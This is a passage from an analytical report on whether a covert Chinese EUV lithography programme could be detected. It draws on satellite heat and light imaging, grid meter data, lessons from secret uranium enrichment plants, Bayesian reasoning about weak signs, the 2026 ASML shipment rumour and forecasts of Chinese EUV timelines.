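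Neighbouring roofs can easily differ by several degrees, so the outlet would not stand out in a Landsat or ECOSTRESS image. In a HotSat-2 image, it would fill about one pixel or, if centred where four pixels meet, warm each of them by 2.5°C. At the site's full 4.9 MW, air-cooled equipment would have about 59 square metres of outlets, enough to fill nearly five pixels.

HotSat-2 works in the mid-wave infrared, at about 3.7 to 5 micrometres. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) point out in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that it lacks the pair of longer-wave channels that scientists use to correct sea temperatures for water vapour. This matters less here, because an analyst mainly needs to know whether one fan is warmer than the next. Reflected sunlight interferes more at these wavelengths, which is another reason to use night images.

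Night images may miss test stands because engineers may run them mainly by day. If a stand runs for six hours a day at random times, one image has a 25% chance of showing it running, and eight images have a 90% chance of doing so at least once. If it runs only in office hours, eight night images will all miss it.

### Tests on data centres and refineries

No published test establishes the smallest load a satellite can detect. Most involve sites many times larger than the development centre, and some do not separate waste heat from solar heating. A Landsat image in a poster by HAQAST (2025), a NASA-funded research team, shows a data centre in Atlanta that is visibly warmer than the buildings around it, but a large roof could look like that from sunlight alone.

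The same problem affects a much larger study from the University of Cambridge. Researchers there compared NASA surface temperatures around data centres from 2004 to 2024 and found average warming of about 2°C. Fortune (2026) reports that the effect extended about 10 kilometres from the sites. Judge (2026) argues in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* that concrete roofs and car parks alone could explain the result. The temperature data had 500-metre pixels, and most of the sites were small, around 10 to 20 MW.

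Judge works for the Uptime Institute, which serves the data centre industry, but arithmetic supports the objection. Spreading 20 MW over a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres would add 0.06 watts per square metre. Midday sun delivers more than 15,000 times as much. Waste heat can't plausibly warm an area that large by a measurable amount.

A fair test for waste heat at a suspected scanner site would compare images of the finished building from before and after it starts operating, in the same season and weather. Comparing images from before and after construction is a mistake, because replacing a field with a hall and a car park warms the surface even if nobody ever switches on a machine.

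Ground measurements are more convincing. Between June and October 2025, the Arizona team drove cars with temperature sensors upwind and downwind of four Phoenix-area data centres of 36 to 169 MW. The air downwind was 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer on average, and the effect was measurable up to about 500 metres away. If 36 MW caused 0.9°C of warming and the effect scaled with power, the development centre's 1.9 MW would cause less than 0.05°C, which passing traffic could easily exceed.

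High-resolution thermal images look more promising, although the evidence comes mostly from the company that sells them. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-metre image of a bitcoin-mining centre in Rockdale, Texas, one of the largest data centres in the United States. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* explains that HotSat-1 took the image before its camera failed. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, SatVu said the image showed which substations and cooling systems were under load. The article also mentions earlier HotSat-1 images of heat trails behind locomotives. A large diesel locomotive gives off a few megawatts of heat, about as much as the development centre, but its exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than air from a chiller.

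HotSat-2's first published images show two refineries and a gas plant. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) says the satellite recorded activity at a Cuban refinery on 25 April, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. It also estimates that an Australian gas plant was running at 50% of capacity. The release does not compare that figure with the plant's records or give a margin of error. Furnaces and flares at such plants are also far hotter than anything a light source test stand puts outdoors.

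HotSat-2 could probably detect warm air-cooled equipment at the development centre on a clear, cool night, but nobody has published a test at that scale. A detection would show that something inside was producing heat. If several images showed the same fans warm on some nights and cold on others, that would be consistent with irregular testing, but also with a factory whose night shift changes.

A builder who expected thermal imaging could use evaporative cooling or release the heat into a river. Adding 4.9 MW of heat to a river flowing at 100 cubic metres a second would warm the water by 0.012°C. Teague and colleagues concluded that even an underwater data centre of 150 to 200 MW would probably escape thermal detection in most open coastal waters, because currents would dilute its heat until the warming was smaller than natural temperature variation. The builder might still need a permit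 for the water intake, and the pipes would be visible during construction.

### Night-time lights

Satellites also measure artificial light at night, which economists use as a rough guide to economic activity. The most widely used images come from VIIRS, an instrument on American weather satellites, and have pixels about 750 metres across. A site 200 metres across would fill only 7% of a pixel. Most of its light would come from street lamps and car parks, and a windowless cleanroom would add none.

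A new light in an empty area could reveal a remote site or the start of night work. In Shenzhen or Shanghai, it would not stand out from the lights around it. Its brightness would not indicate the site's electrical load either, since ten 100-watt lamps use a thousandth as much power as one test stand and are much easier to see.

### Who holds the meter readings

The people who could answer the question directly already have the data. The table gives typical arrangements, which vary between countries.

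| Holder | Usual detail | What an outsider can get |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Single machines, sometimes every second | Only what the owner agrees to release |
| Local electricity supplier | The site's main meter, often every 15 minutes, and its transformer capacity | Normally nothing about a named customer |
| Grid control room | Load on lines and substations, minute by minute | Usually only regional totals |
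| Energy authority | Forecasts for new projects, returns from large users | Some decisions and lists of names |
| Statistics office | Totals by industry and region, monthly or yearly | The totals, but no single firm's return |

In most of China, either State Grid or China Southern Power Grid, both state-owned, runs the network and supplies customers. The Chinese government could therefore check a suspected site quickly if it wanted to, but a foreign government has no similar right.

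*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes monitoring another country's energy use without its consent, either by obtaining grid data through espionage or by using devices that measure activity on the grid. Intelligence agencies may do either, but a university researcher has no lawful way to copy a Chinese customer's meter data. Since 2023, China's counter-espionage law has expressly covered data related to national security, so even asking a grid employee for readings could be dangerous.

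A neighbour on the same power line might detect a stand starting up without access to the site's meter. If the shared 10-kilovolt line has a resistance of half an ohm, starting a 1 MW stand lowers its voltage by about 0.5%, and a logger plugged into an office socket could record the dip. Lifts, furnaces and the grid's own adjustments cause dips too. Someone would also have to rent the office, and Chinese authorities might treat the logging as spying.

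Published electricity figures cover areas too large to reveal the site. Shanghai's peak demand in summer 2025 was about 8,600 times the development centre's. China uses roughly 10 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, and the site would account for less than two millionths of that. Wasil and colleagues cite economists who compared China's energy use with its reported growth to test whether the growth figures were exaggerated, but that method relies on national totals and cannot be used to find one building.

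Company reports are only slightly better. A large listed chipmaker such as SMIC publishes a company-wide total, but a private start-up does not have to publish anything.

Chinese provinces also publish lists of "key energy users", which normally include those using at least 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, or 5,000 where the authorities choose the lower limit. The development centre would not appear, because its 17 GWh equals about 2,000 tonnes. If the authorities published the decision on its energy review, that would add only a forecast of annual energy use.

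An agreement on scanners could require the electricity supplier's 15-minute meter readings for named sites, or for every customer above a certain size. A day of readings would show a test stand that ran for several hours, but tests of only a minute or two would be much less obvious. Someone would also need to check who shares the connection. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a country could hide a data centre's energy use by putting the data centre inside a power plant, and a test stand there could take power before it reached any customer's meter.

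Batteries could hide the steps more cheaply. To make a stand that draws 1 MW for six hours look like a constant 0.25 MW load, a battery would have to supply 0.75 MW for those six hours, or 4.5 MWh. Current batteries of about that size fit in one shipping container. Charging losses would slightly raise the site's monthly electricity use, and the container would be visible from above. But many Chinese factories already have one to store electricity when it is cheap and use it when prices are high.

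## What searches for secret enrichment plants and data centres have taught

No government has yet had to enforce a cap on lithography scanners. But governments have searched for secret uranium enrichment plants for decades, and since 2024 researchers have published several papers on how secret data centres could be found under an agreement on AI. Power and heat revealed some of these facilities but were no help in finding others, so comparing a scanner programme with them helps to judge how easily its own power use and heat would reveal it.

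### Two ways to enrich uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and a bomb typically needs about 90%. Enrichment plants turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and separate the lighter molecules from the heavier ones. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Figures in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) imply that it takes about 5,000 SWU to produce 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, roughly enough for one bomb.

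The older method, gaseous diffusion, pumps the gas through porous barriers, which lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. Each stage separates the molecules so little that reaching weapons grade takes about 4,000 stages, each with at least one compressor (Hui Zhang, *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification*, 2000). A gas centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules gather at the wall. It separates them so much better that 30 to 40 stages are enough (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, 2008).

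Diffusion uses 2.3 to 3 MWh of electricity per SWU. A Pakistani P-2 centrifuge draws 200 watts and produces 5 SWU a year, so it uses 0.35 MWh per SWU. That makes it about seven to nine times as efficient, which only partly explains why centrifuge plants are so much harder to find. At 2.5 MWh per SWU, a diffusion plant for one bomb a year would average 1.4 MW, about as much as one High-NA EUV scanner. But a plant that small would still need thousands of stages, so states built huge diffusion plants, whereas centrifuge plants can be small.

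| Plant | Load | Area of process buildings | Load per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio (diffusion) | 2,260 MW | 350,000 m² | about 6,000 W |
| Lanzhou, China (diffusion) | 86 MW | 36,000 m² | 2,400 W |
| 1,000 P-2 centrifuges | 0.2 MW | 500 m² | 400 W |

Wood and colleagues give a wider gap. They put diffusion plants at 10,000 watts per square metre and centrifuge plants at 160, which is about the same as a catering business.

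The first large diffusion plant was K-25, built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War. The Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building* describes a U-shaped building half a mile long, with 12,000 workers. Its electricity use is less certain. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, as writing that by 1945 the plant used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. But Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, calculates that all of Oak Ridge averaged 269 MW in August 1945, its peak month. Most of that went to Y-12, a separate plant that enriched uranium with magnets.

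Even if K-25 had used all 269 MW, Kemp's comparison would imply that Detroit used only about 90 MW, or less than 60 watts per resident including factories, which is implausibly low for a city full of war industry. Reed also puts Oak Ridge's share of America's electricity at about 0.9%, correcting the famous claim that it was a seventh. The larger figure probably compared Oak Ridge with its regional supplier alone. Oak Ridge's power lines could carry 310 MW, of which 200 MW were for Y-12, so K-25 may have drawn about 100 MW, still 500 times as much as the small centrifuge plant.

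### Why heat gave away only the large plants

More than 90% of a diffusion plant's electricity turns into heat as the compressors squeeze the gas, so the plant needs cooling towers or a river to take that heat away. The gas also has to stay above about 70°C to avoid condensing, which makes the process halls hot. At Portsmouth, each hall covers several of the 120-metre thermal pixels of Landsat-5, launched in 1984. Hui Zhang found that all three hot roofs stood out in an image from March 1994.

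*Monitoring large enrichment plants using thermal imagery from commercial satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) studies the same plant and concludes that, in clear weather, images could very likely show for most of the year that it was running. It nevertheless rejects thermal images as a stand-alone check, even for very large plants, partly because an owner could take countermeasures. *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000) is mainly about confirming that known plants have shut down, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

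Thermal imaging from satellites became unreliable at power levels well above those of a scanner programme. In a Landsat-5 image of the Lanzhou enrichment plant from February 1989, Hui Zhang saw no clear sign of heat from the roof. The plant may have been idle, or 86 MW may have been too little to detect in a building half a pixel wide. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, compared images of a 60 MW research reactor near New York from a day when it was running and a day when it was not, and found no convincing difference. Thermal satellites now produce sharper images, but 60 MW is twelve times the peak load of the hypothetical development centre with three test stands and a prototype.

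Centrifuge plants need no cooling towers. Hui Zhang estimated that detecting their warmer roofs would require 20-metre pixels and an accuracy of 0.1°C. The commercial satellite HotSat-2 has much smaller pixels, but neighbouring roofs often differ by several degrees for ordinary reasons.

Other physical traces fade within a short distance. Most pipes in a centrifuge plant are below atmospheric pressure, so air leaks in and very little uranium gets out. Wood and colleagues say nobody could detect traces of that uranium more than a few kilometres away. Habib calculated that the magnetic field from 1,000 centrifuge motors might be measurable at 0.5 to 3 kilometres, but 10 millimetres of aluminium around each motor would cut that to a few hundred metres. An inspector would need to know roughly where the plant was before either method could help.

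An earlier production step may be easier to find. *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6* (Kemp, 2008) proposed searching for the conversion plant that makes the uranium gas, because it may release more detectable particles than the centrifuges. The equivalents for lithography are the plants that make the drive lasers and mirrors, which can be large or draw a lot of power but release nothing as distinctive as uranium.

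### How Natanz and Fordow came to light

Iran's enrichment programme began in secret in the 1980s and received its first centrifuge blueprints and parts from abroad in 1987. An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the Natanz site in August 2002, though intelligence agencies may have known about it earlier. Habib uses the case to show that satellite images become useful only after analysts have used other information to locate a centrifuge plant.

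Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building two centrifuge plants. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then found evidence of undeclared experiments and traces of highly enriched uranium.

Satellite images became useful once the location of a site was known. A photograph released in January 2006 marked the underground halls at Natanz, which Iran had designed for about 50,000 centrifuges. But an analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite Photo Shows Activity at Iran Nuclear Plant* said that nothing about the site showed whether it was for military use, because civilian and military enrichment use the same equipment. After an explosion at Natanz in 2020, Stanford researchers used software to count vehicles in 84 satellite images. Defense One (2021) reports that they dated the start of work on a new site to a two-week period and found nine times as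 many vehicles there over the next three months.

Iran built its second secret plant, Fordow, under a mountain. Inzonex's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant* puts it about 80 to 90 metres deep. Iran told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders announced it publicly. American officials said their intelligence agencies had been watching the site for years, but did not explain in detail how they had identified it, so it is unclear how much satellite images helped. Images can show tunnel entrances and spoil heaps, but a tunnel can have many purposes.

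North Korea's Hagap site shows how wrong a guess about a tunnel can be. American intelligence had known about it since 1996 and suspected a reprocessing plant, an explosives test site or an underground reactor. Arms Control Wonk (2014) quotes a later view that it was merely an archive for the ruling party. The Institute for Science and International Security (2018) described a suspected enrichment plant called Kangsong without knowing its exact location, and governments still disagreed about what the site was.

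Analysts have done better where a state did not hide that it enriched uranium. In *China's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, Hui Zhang (2015) combined published information with satellite images to identify ten operating centrifuge facilities at four Chinese sites and estimate their capacity. Albright, Burkhard and Pabian, in *Pakistan's Growing Uranium Enrichment Program*, used images to identify a probable centrifuge plant under construction near Kahuta, already a known enrichment site.

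### Kemp's argument and the replies

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that centrifuges have made it nearly impossible to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling technology. Nearly every state could build the basic design from the 1960s without foreign help or restricted materials. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could run a plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and perhaps cost as little as $20 million. Because such a plant is so hard to detect, Kemp wants governments to concentrate on why states seek nuclear weapons.

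The evidence is mainly historical. Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. The remaining obstacle for a state is knowing how to run a research programme. Libya failed at that, and Iraq possibly did too.

In a later review, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), Kemp says research could improve the prospects of finding covert programmes. But Kemp notes that nobody has deployed a robust system and expects long-term verification to need other methods, because countermeasures are simple.

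The replies dispute the article's policy argument more than its physics. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, praises the research but doubts that one article can settle whether to restrict technology or reduce demand for weapons, a question that has divided American experts since 1945. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that new technologies, including satellites, neither help nor hinder proliferation by themselves.

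Iran's history is a stronger counterargument. Its programme stayed secret for 15 years, which supports Kemp, but the opposition group exposed Natanz more than three years before Iran tested its first full cascade of 164 centrifuges there. Governments can therefore learn of a plant early enough to respond even if no sensor detects it. Nobody knows how often this happens, because nobody can count the programmes that remain secret.

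Enrichment may become even harder to detect. Laser Focus World's *SILEX laser uranium enrichment technology may create new nuclear-proliferation risks* (2016) reports an estimate that a laser process could produce 32.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a 15-by-20-metre laboratory. Lithography could also become harder to detect if more efficient drive lasers reduce the power EUV sources need.

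### Satellites in plans for AI agreements

Papers on AI agreements differ on how much to expect from remote sensing. Wasil and colleagues are the most hopeful. They suggest that satellites could detect unauthorised data centres and chip factories by their visual and heat signatures, and they call infrared "particularly promising" because a computer's heat is hard to mask. But they also list ways to evade detection, including building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water, and they accept that an owner could disguise a data centre as another energy-hungry facility.

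An analyst who knew a data centre's energy use could estimate how much computing it had done, but the estimate might only be accurate enough to catch large violations.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips through their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". They reason that hidden sites may be hard to find, and that developers can increasingly spread one training run across many sites. Only a few companies make the chips, so monitors could count them at the source and then follow them.

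*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks. Three use security features in the chips or devices attached to them, and the others use whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The paper lists satellite images among "less robust" supplements to these layers, even though the violations it considers use thousands of chips for months.

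The plan to track chips would be hard to copy for a cap on scanners. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow partly because it depends on ASML's scanners. A home-built scanner has no outside seller to count it, and its maker could also produce the most revealing parts at home. The three layers that rely on people would be much easier to apply to scanners.

### What cooling equipment revealed at Horinger

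Huawei's Horinger data centre shows how useful outdoor equipment can be as evidence at a large site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that the site's computers use 170 MW and have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

Epoch AI followed the site building by building. The first was operating by June 2025, with an estimated 42 MW. Images from March 2026 showed cooling towers on another building but no water vapour above them, and a crane still stood overhead, so the analysts did not count it. By May, its fans were turning and cars were parked in front, so they added it, bringing the total to 87 MW. A third building brought the total to 170 MW in August. The analysts excluded one zone of the campus because it lacks the cooling capacity that AI computing normally needs.

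But Huawei was not hiding the campus. Construction began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and the analysts also used company disclosures and a local government notice. To convert megawatts into computing power, they had to estimate which Huawei chips were inside.

Nuclear analysts use similar evidence at known sites. Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, concluded from periodic steam emissions that a reprocessing plant in China's Gansu province had probably started up.

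Moderate errors are tolerable at Horinger's scale. With Epoch AI's usual error factor of 1.4, the true figure behind an estimate of 170 MW could be anywhere from about 120 to 240 MW. The lower figure is 50 MW below the estimate, and 50 MW is ten times the peak load of the whole development centre.

### Where lithography falls on the scale

The table compares each stage of a scanner programme with the small centrifuge plant and with Lanzhou, the diffusion plant that Landsat-5 may have missed. The table excludes the cleanrooms and offices at the separate development sites.

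| Stage or machine | Load | Multiple of the centrifuge plant | Share of Lanzhou's load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component laboratory | 0.05 MW | 0.25 | 0.06% |
| Two immersion scanners under test | 0.3 MW | 1.5 | 0.3% |
| EUV source test stand, while running | 1 MW | 5 | 1.2% |
| EUV prototype | 1.2 MW | 6 | 1.4% |
| Assembly hall with two EUV scanners running | 2.5 MW | 12 | 3% |
| KEK-type linear accelerator | 5–10 MW | 25–50 | 6–12% |
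| Fab where the finished scanner runs | 104 MW | 520 | 120% |

In proportional terms, the power use of every stage before the fab is closer to the centrifuge plant's than to Lanzhou's, except for the accelerator, which is closer to Lanzhou across its whole range. Component work and immersion scanners are hard to tell from a centrifuge plant by power use. A test stand that runs for two hours a day averages 83 kW, less than half what the centrifuges draw.

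EUV work at full power is somewhat more visible. The assembly hall's load is about 800 watts per square metre, twice that of the centrifuge plant and a third of Lanzhou's. It also needs outdoor cooling equipment, which a centrifuge plant does not. An analyst who already had the address could therefore learn more about an EUV site than about a centrifuge plant, but would still have trouble finding the address, since both the Shenzhen prototype and Natanz became public through human sources.

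The last row is misleading on its own. A fab is as easy to find as a large data centre, but one more scanner adds only about 1% to its power load. Detecting that scanner is similar to monitoring a declared enrichment plant, where Hui Zhang expected satellites to be less useful because they could hardly distinguish civilian from military production.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear inspectors can wipe surfaces inside a suspected plant and test the dust for enriched uranium, as they did in Iran. Lithography has no equivalent material to test for, because tin and hydrogen are common in industry. Tin on a swab, for example, could have come from a soldering bench.

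The IAEA also has legal rights to inspect nuclear sites, and a scanner agreement would have to create similar rights. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* reports that the IAEA's safeguards chief conceded that even the extra powers in its Additional Protocol could not guarantee the discovery of every secret site. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) found that inspectors could verify declarations at declared sites with high confidence, but it treated secret production as a separate problem.

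Other differences favour whoever enforces a scanner cap. A small centrifuge plant can produce the uranium for a bomb by itself, so missing one could be disastrous. A scanner is useless without the rest of a fab, and one extra machine would add little to the world's chip output. Centrifuge operators can switch from reactor fuel to weapons-grade uranium within days. A new scanner maker would probably need years to go from a prototype to regular production, which leaves more time for a source to come forward.

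An EUV programme may draw about as much power as a centrifuge plant, but far more people have to know about it, so there would also be more potential human sources. Kemp's centrifuge plant needs a few dozen people, whereas ASML depends on thousands of suppliers. A follower could manage with fewer, but it would still need specialists in optics, lasers, vacuum systems and precision mechanics.

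## Combining weak signs into a judgement

Several outward signs together might identify a scanner site, although no single sign does. How much they prove depends mainly on how many unrelated buildings an analyst has to search and whether the signs have a common cause.

### One site among a thousand

Suppose that 1,000 buildings in a city could hold an EUV source test stand and exactly one does. One sign, such as cooling plant too large for the building, appears at 90% of real sites and 5% of the others. (These figures are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.) An analyst who flags every building with the sign should expect to flag about 50 innocent ones (999 × 0.05) and has a 90% chance of flagging the real one. The chance that any one flagged building is real is therefore

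0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 50) = 1.8%

A reader could easily guess 90% instead by confusing the share of real sites that show the sign with the share of flagged buildings that are real sites.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes it simple to add more signs:

new odds = old odds × (share of real sites with the sign ÷ share of other sites with it)

The ratio here is 90 ÷ 5, or 18, and the odds start at 1 to 999. If the signs are independent, meaning that seeing one at an innocent building doesn't make the others more likely there, each new sign multiplies the odds by 18.

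| Independent signs required | Innocent buildings that show all of them | Chance that a flagged building is real | Chance of flagging the real site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.8% | 90% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 24% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 85% | 73% |

Three signs of this strength are enough to make a good case against one building on an otherwise hopeless list. But requiring all three leaves a 27% chance that the real site lacks at least one and is missed.

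The 85% also depends on knowing that the city contains a site. If the chance of that is only 50%, the figure falls to 74%, and if it is 10%, to 37%. The false alarm rate is just as important. If each sign appeared at 10% of innocent buildings instead of 5%, the original 85% would fall to 42%.

### When three signs are really one

Roof plant, a large power connection and a cleanroom permit are not independent signs, because a cleanroom causes all three. A medicine maker that builds one needs fresh-air units on the roof, electricity for the fans and chillers, and the same permits. An analyst who has already found the permit learns little more from finding the roof plant.

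Suppose 5% of innocent buildings have the roof plant, 80% of those also have the power connection, and 90% of the buildings with both have the permit. About 36 of the 999 innocent buildings then show all three signs. Even if 85% of real sites also show all three, the chance that a building with all three signs is a real site is 2.3%, barely higher than with one sign. The three signs together multiply the odds by 24, compared with 5,832 if they were independent.

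The same problem affects missed detections. A builder who rents space in an old factory with spare power and an existing cleanroom may avoid all three signs at once.

Analysts can test whether the signs are independent before they accuse anyone. They could survey 1,000 buildings that they know are not used for lithography development and count how many show all three signs. If each sign appears at 5% of these buildings and the signs are independent, probably at most one building will show all three. If 30 do, analysts should treat the three signs together as little more evidence than one alone.

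Better evidence comes from signs with different causes. A medicine maker may have a cleanroom, but that doesn't explain recruiting specialists in tin plasma or buying parts from old lithography machines. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*, which retells the December 2025 Reuters report, auctions of older ASML equipment in China continued as recently as October 2025. Ordinary chipmakers buy used machines too, but a buyer that runs no fab would stand out. Such recruitment and purchases, together with cooling plant at the same address, would be much stronger evidence than three kinds of building services.

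Reports from human sources are also fairly independent of evidence from rooftop equipment. If each of 2,000 people on a project had an independent one in 2,000 chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. But fear of punishment and strict separation between teams can keep everyone quiet at once, so this figure is probably too high for a secret state project.

### The June 2026 rumour

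A rumour about ASML shows how repetition can look like confirmation. On 18 June 2026, Bloomberg reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had raised concerns with ASML's leaders in several meetings that one of its EUV machines might have reached China. The next day, ASML said it had never shipped an EUV machine there, or any component, module or equipment specially designed for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). The Dutch foreign ministry said it enforced its licensing rules very strictly, but did not address the claim itself.

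Later headlines went further than Bloomberg, which had reported a concern that a machine might have reached China. The headline of Zafar's *ASML May Have Shipped Banned Machine To China Says US Government* (2026) named ASML as the possible shipper. Three days later, the headline of Trivium China's *US tells ASML it believes EUV tool has reached China* (2026) presented the concern as a belief, although the article itself still mentioned only fears.

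All these reports go back to Bloomberg, so together they are no stronger evidence than one report. Suppose an analyst starts with a 1% chance that an EUV machine has reached China and thinks such a report is five times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false. One report raises the chance to about 5%. An analyst who mistook three versions of it for independent reports would raise it to about 56%.

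The physical objections to the claim were stronger than the evidence for it. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports scepticism and even ridicule from industry observers. A 180-tonne machine travels in large cargo planes and needs lengthy installation, calibration and service. The Reuters story gives no address, seller or serial number for the supposed machine.

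ASML's denial covers only its own shipments. It could still be true if a customer elsewhere had resold a machine, though ASML would probably have noticed when the customer stopped needing parts for it. The objections about weight also apply less to separate components. Lutnick's concern could be a garbled version of the story about salvaged ASML parts in the Shenzhen prototype, but nobody has publicly shown a link.

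Inspectors with access to chip factories could settle such a claim within months by comparing the serial numbers on the factory floors with a list of EUV machines. Dylan Patel, of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 podcast interview that chipmakers had roughly 250 to 300 of them. No outsider can make that comparison today, and the claim has been denied but not checked.

### How much has to be caught

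A cap can tolerate some misses, and Patel's figures allow a rough estimate of how many. Patel estimates that making the AI chips for a one-gigawatt data centre takes about 2 million EUV passes, where a pass is the exposure of one layer on one wafer. A machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year, so a gigawatt of chips a year needs about three and a half machines. (ASML rates its standard model at 195 wafers an hour or more, probably with a lower dose of light than many production layers need.)

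An early home-built scanner would be much slower. If it exposed 20 wafers an hour and ran half the time, it would make about 88,000 passes a year, and producing a gigawatt of chips a year would take 23 machines. A prototype that exposed 5 wafers an hour and ran a tenth of the time would make about 4,400 passes a year, enough for 2.2 MW of chips. At the earlier estimate of 6 MW for 5,000 chips, it would produce about 1,800 chips a year, before subtracting defective ones.

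Whether 23 slow machines matter depends on how much AI chip production the agreement allows. Patel expects about 700 EUV machines worldwide by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. The secret machines would add 0.5% to that. If the agreement limited the world to 10 gigawatts a year, they would add 10%.

Chipmakers could also get more wafers out of each EUV scanner. A leading-edge logic wafer has about 20 EUV layers, according to Patel. A fab that used EUV for only five of them, and DUV for the rest, could process four times as many logic wafers with the same scanners, although it would probably get worse chips and more defects.

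A programme of 23 machines would be much harder to hide than a prototype. To build them in three years, the maker would have to finish about eight a year. At the newcomer's rate, that would take some 4,800 square metres of assembly hall. Low and colleagues think Chinese demand could exceed 100 EUV machines a year if the country tried to close its gap with the United States in AI chips.

The machines would also need long trials in fabs. Low and colleagues argue that toolmakers learn mainly from real wafers, and they quote a TSMC director who called ASML and TSMC "one team". Chinese chipmakers have so far been reluctant partners. A semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to use a Chinese lithography machine in its fab. Reported tests of Yuliangsheng's DUV machine at SMIC are an exception, though their scale is unclear.

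A secret programme would run these trials in fabs that analysts already know about. If analysts had to search 60 advanced fabs instead of 1,000 buildings, they would need only two independent signs of the strength assumed above, rather than three, to reach the same 85%. Low and colleagues recommend paying more attention to whether machines go into fabs and produce real wafers than to announcements. In Jo's article, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that publicity for a prototype can attract funding.

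### Competing dates for Chinese EUV

The published forecasts seem to differ by more than a decade, largely because they are for different events. In a joint forecast by the AI Futures Project and the publication The Substrate, Low and colleagues estimate when Chinese EUV machines will enter large-scale commercial use for chips at the 5 nm node or better. Their anchor estimate is the late 2030s, which they derive from ASML's history in two ways.

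- The global industry took 23 years to get from the founding of an American EUV consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. Adding 23 years to 2015, when China made EUV a national goal, gives 2038. Adding them to 2021, when serious commercial work began, gives 2044.
- The Shenzhen prototype of 2025 resembles the demonstration machines that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008, 12 to 14 years before 2020. The same interval for China gives 2037 to 2039.

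Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to be able to make many of them. ASML needed another five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production, which Patel calls "production hell". The dates given to Reuters are for an even earlier step, when the Shenzhen prototype first makes working chips. According to Modern Diplomacy, the Chinese authorities want this to happen by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that the Swiss bank UBS considers China unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade.

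The table puts the forecasts on one scale by adding Patel's five to seven years to any date for a first working machine or chip.

| Forecast | Event it dates | Date | Mass production | Years from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official Chinese goal | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 | 2033–2035 | 7–9 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 | 2035–2037 | 9–11 |
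| Patel | Working machines, few made | 2030 | 2035–2037 | 9–11 |
| Low and colleagues, from the prototype | Large-scale commercial use | 2037–2039 | 2037–2039 | 11–13 |
| Low and colleagues, from the start of the effort | Large-scale commercial use | 2038–2044 | 2038–2044 | 12–18 |

On this scale, Patel and the lower range from Low and colleagues nearly agree. They disagree mainly about how long it takes to get from a prototype to production. Low and colleagues count ten years from ASML's first full prototype in 2010 to 5 nm production, and the same interval starting in 2030 would end in 2040.

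ASML is the only company that has done this, so all of these intervals are based on its history alone. China could be faster because it knows which approaches worked and has hired former ASML engineers. For example, it can skip ASML's early work with xenon. Low and colleagues also expect AI to help with software, simulation and experiments, though they call the size of that effect a large source of uncertainty. Other factors could slow China down. Even for some DUV machines, Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive chemicals, and they have barely begun research on the EUV versions. The Shenzhen prototype also relies on foreign parts that its builders could not buy in quantity.

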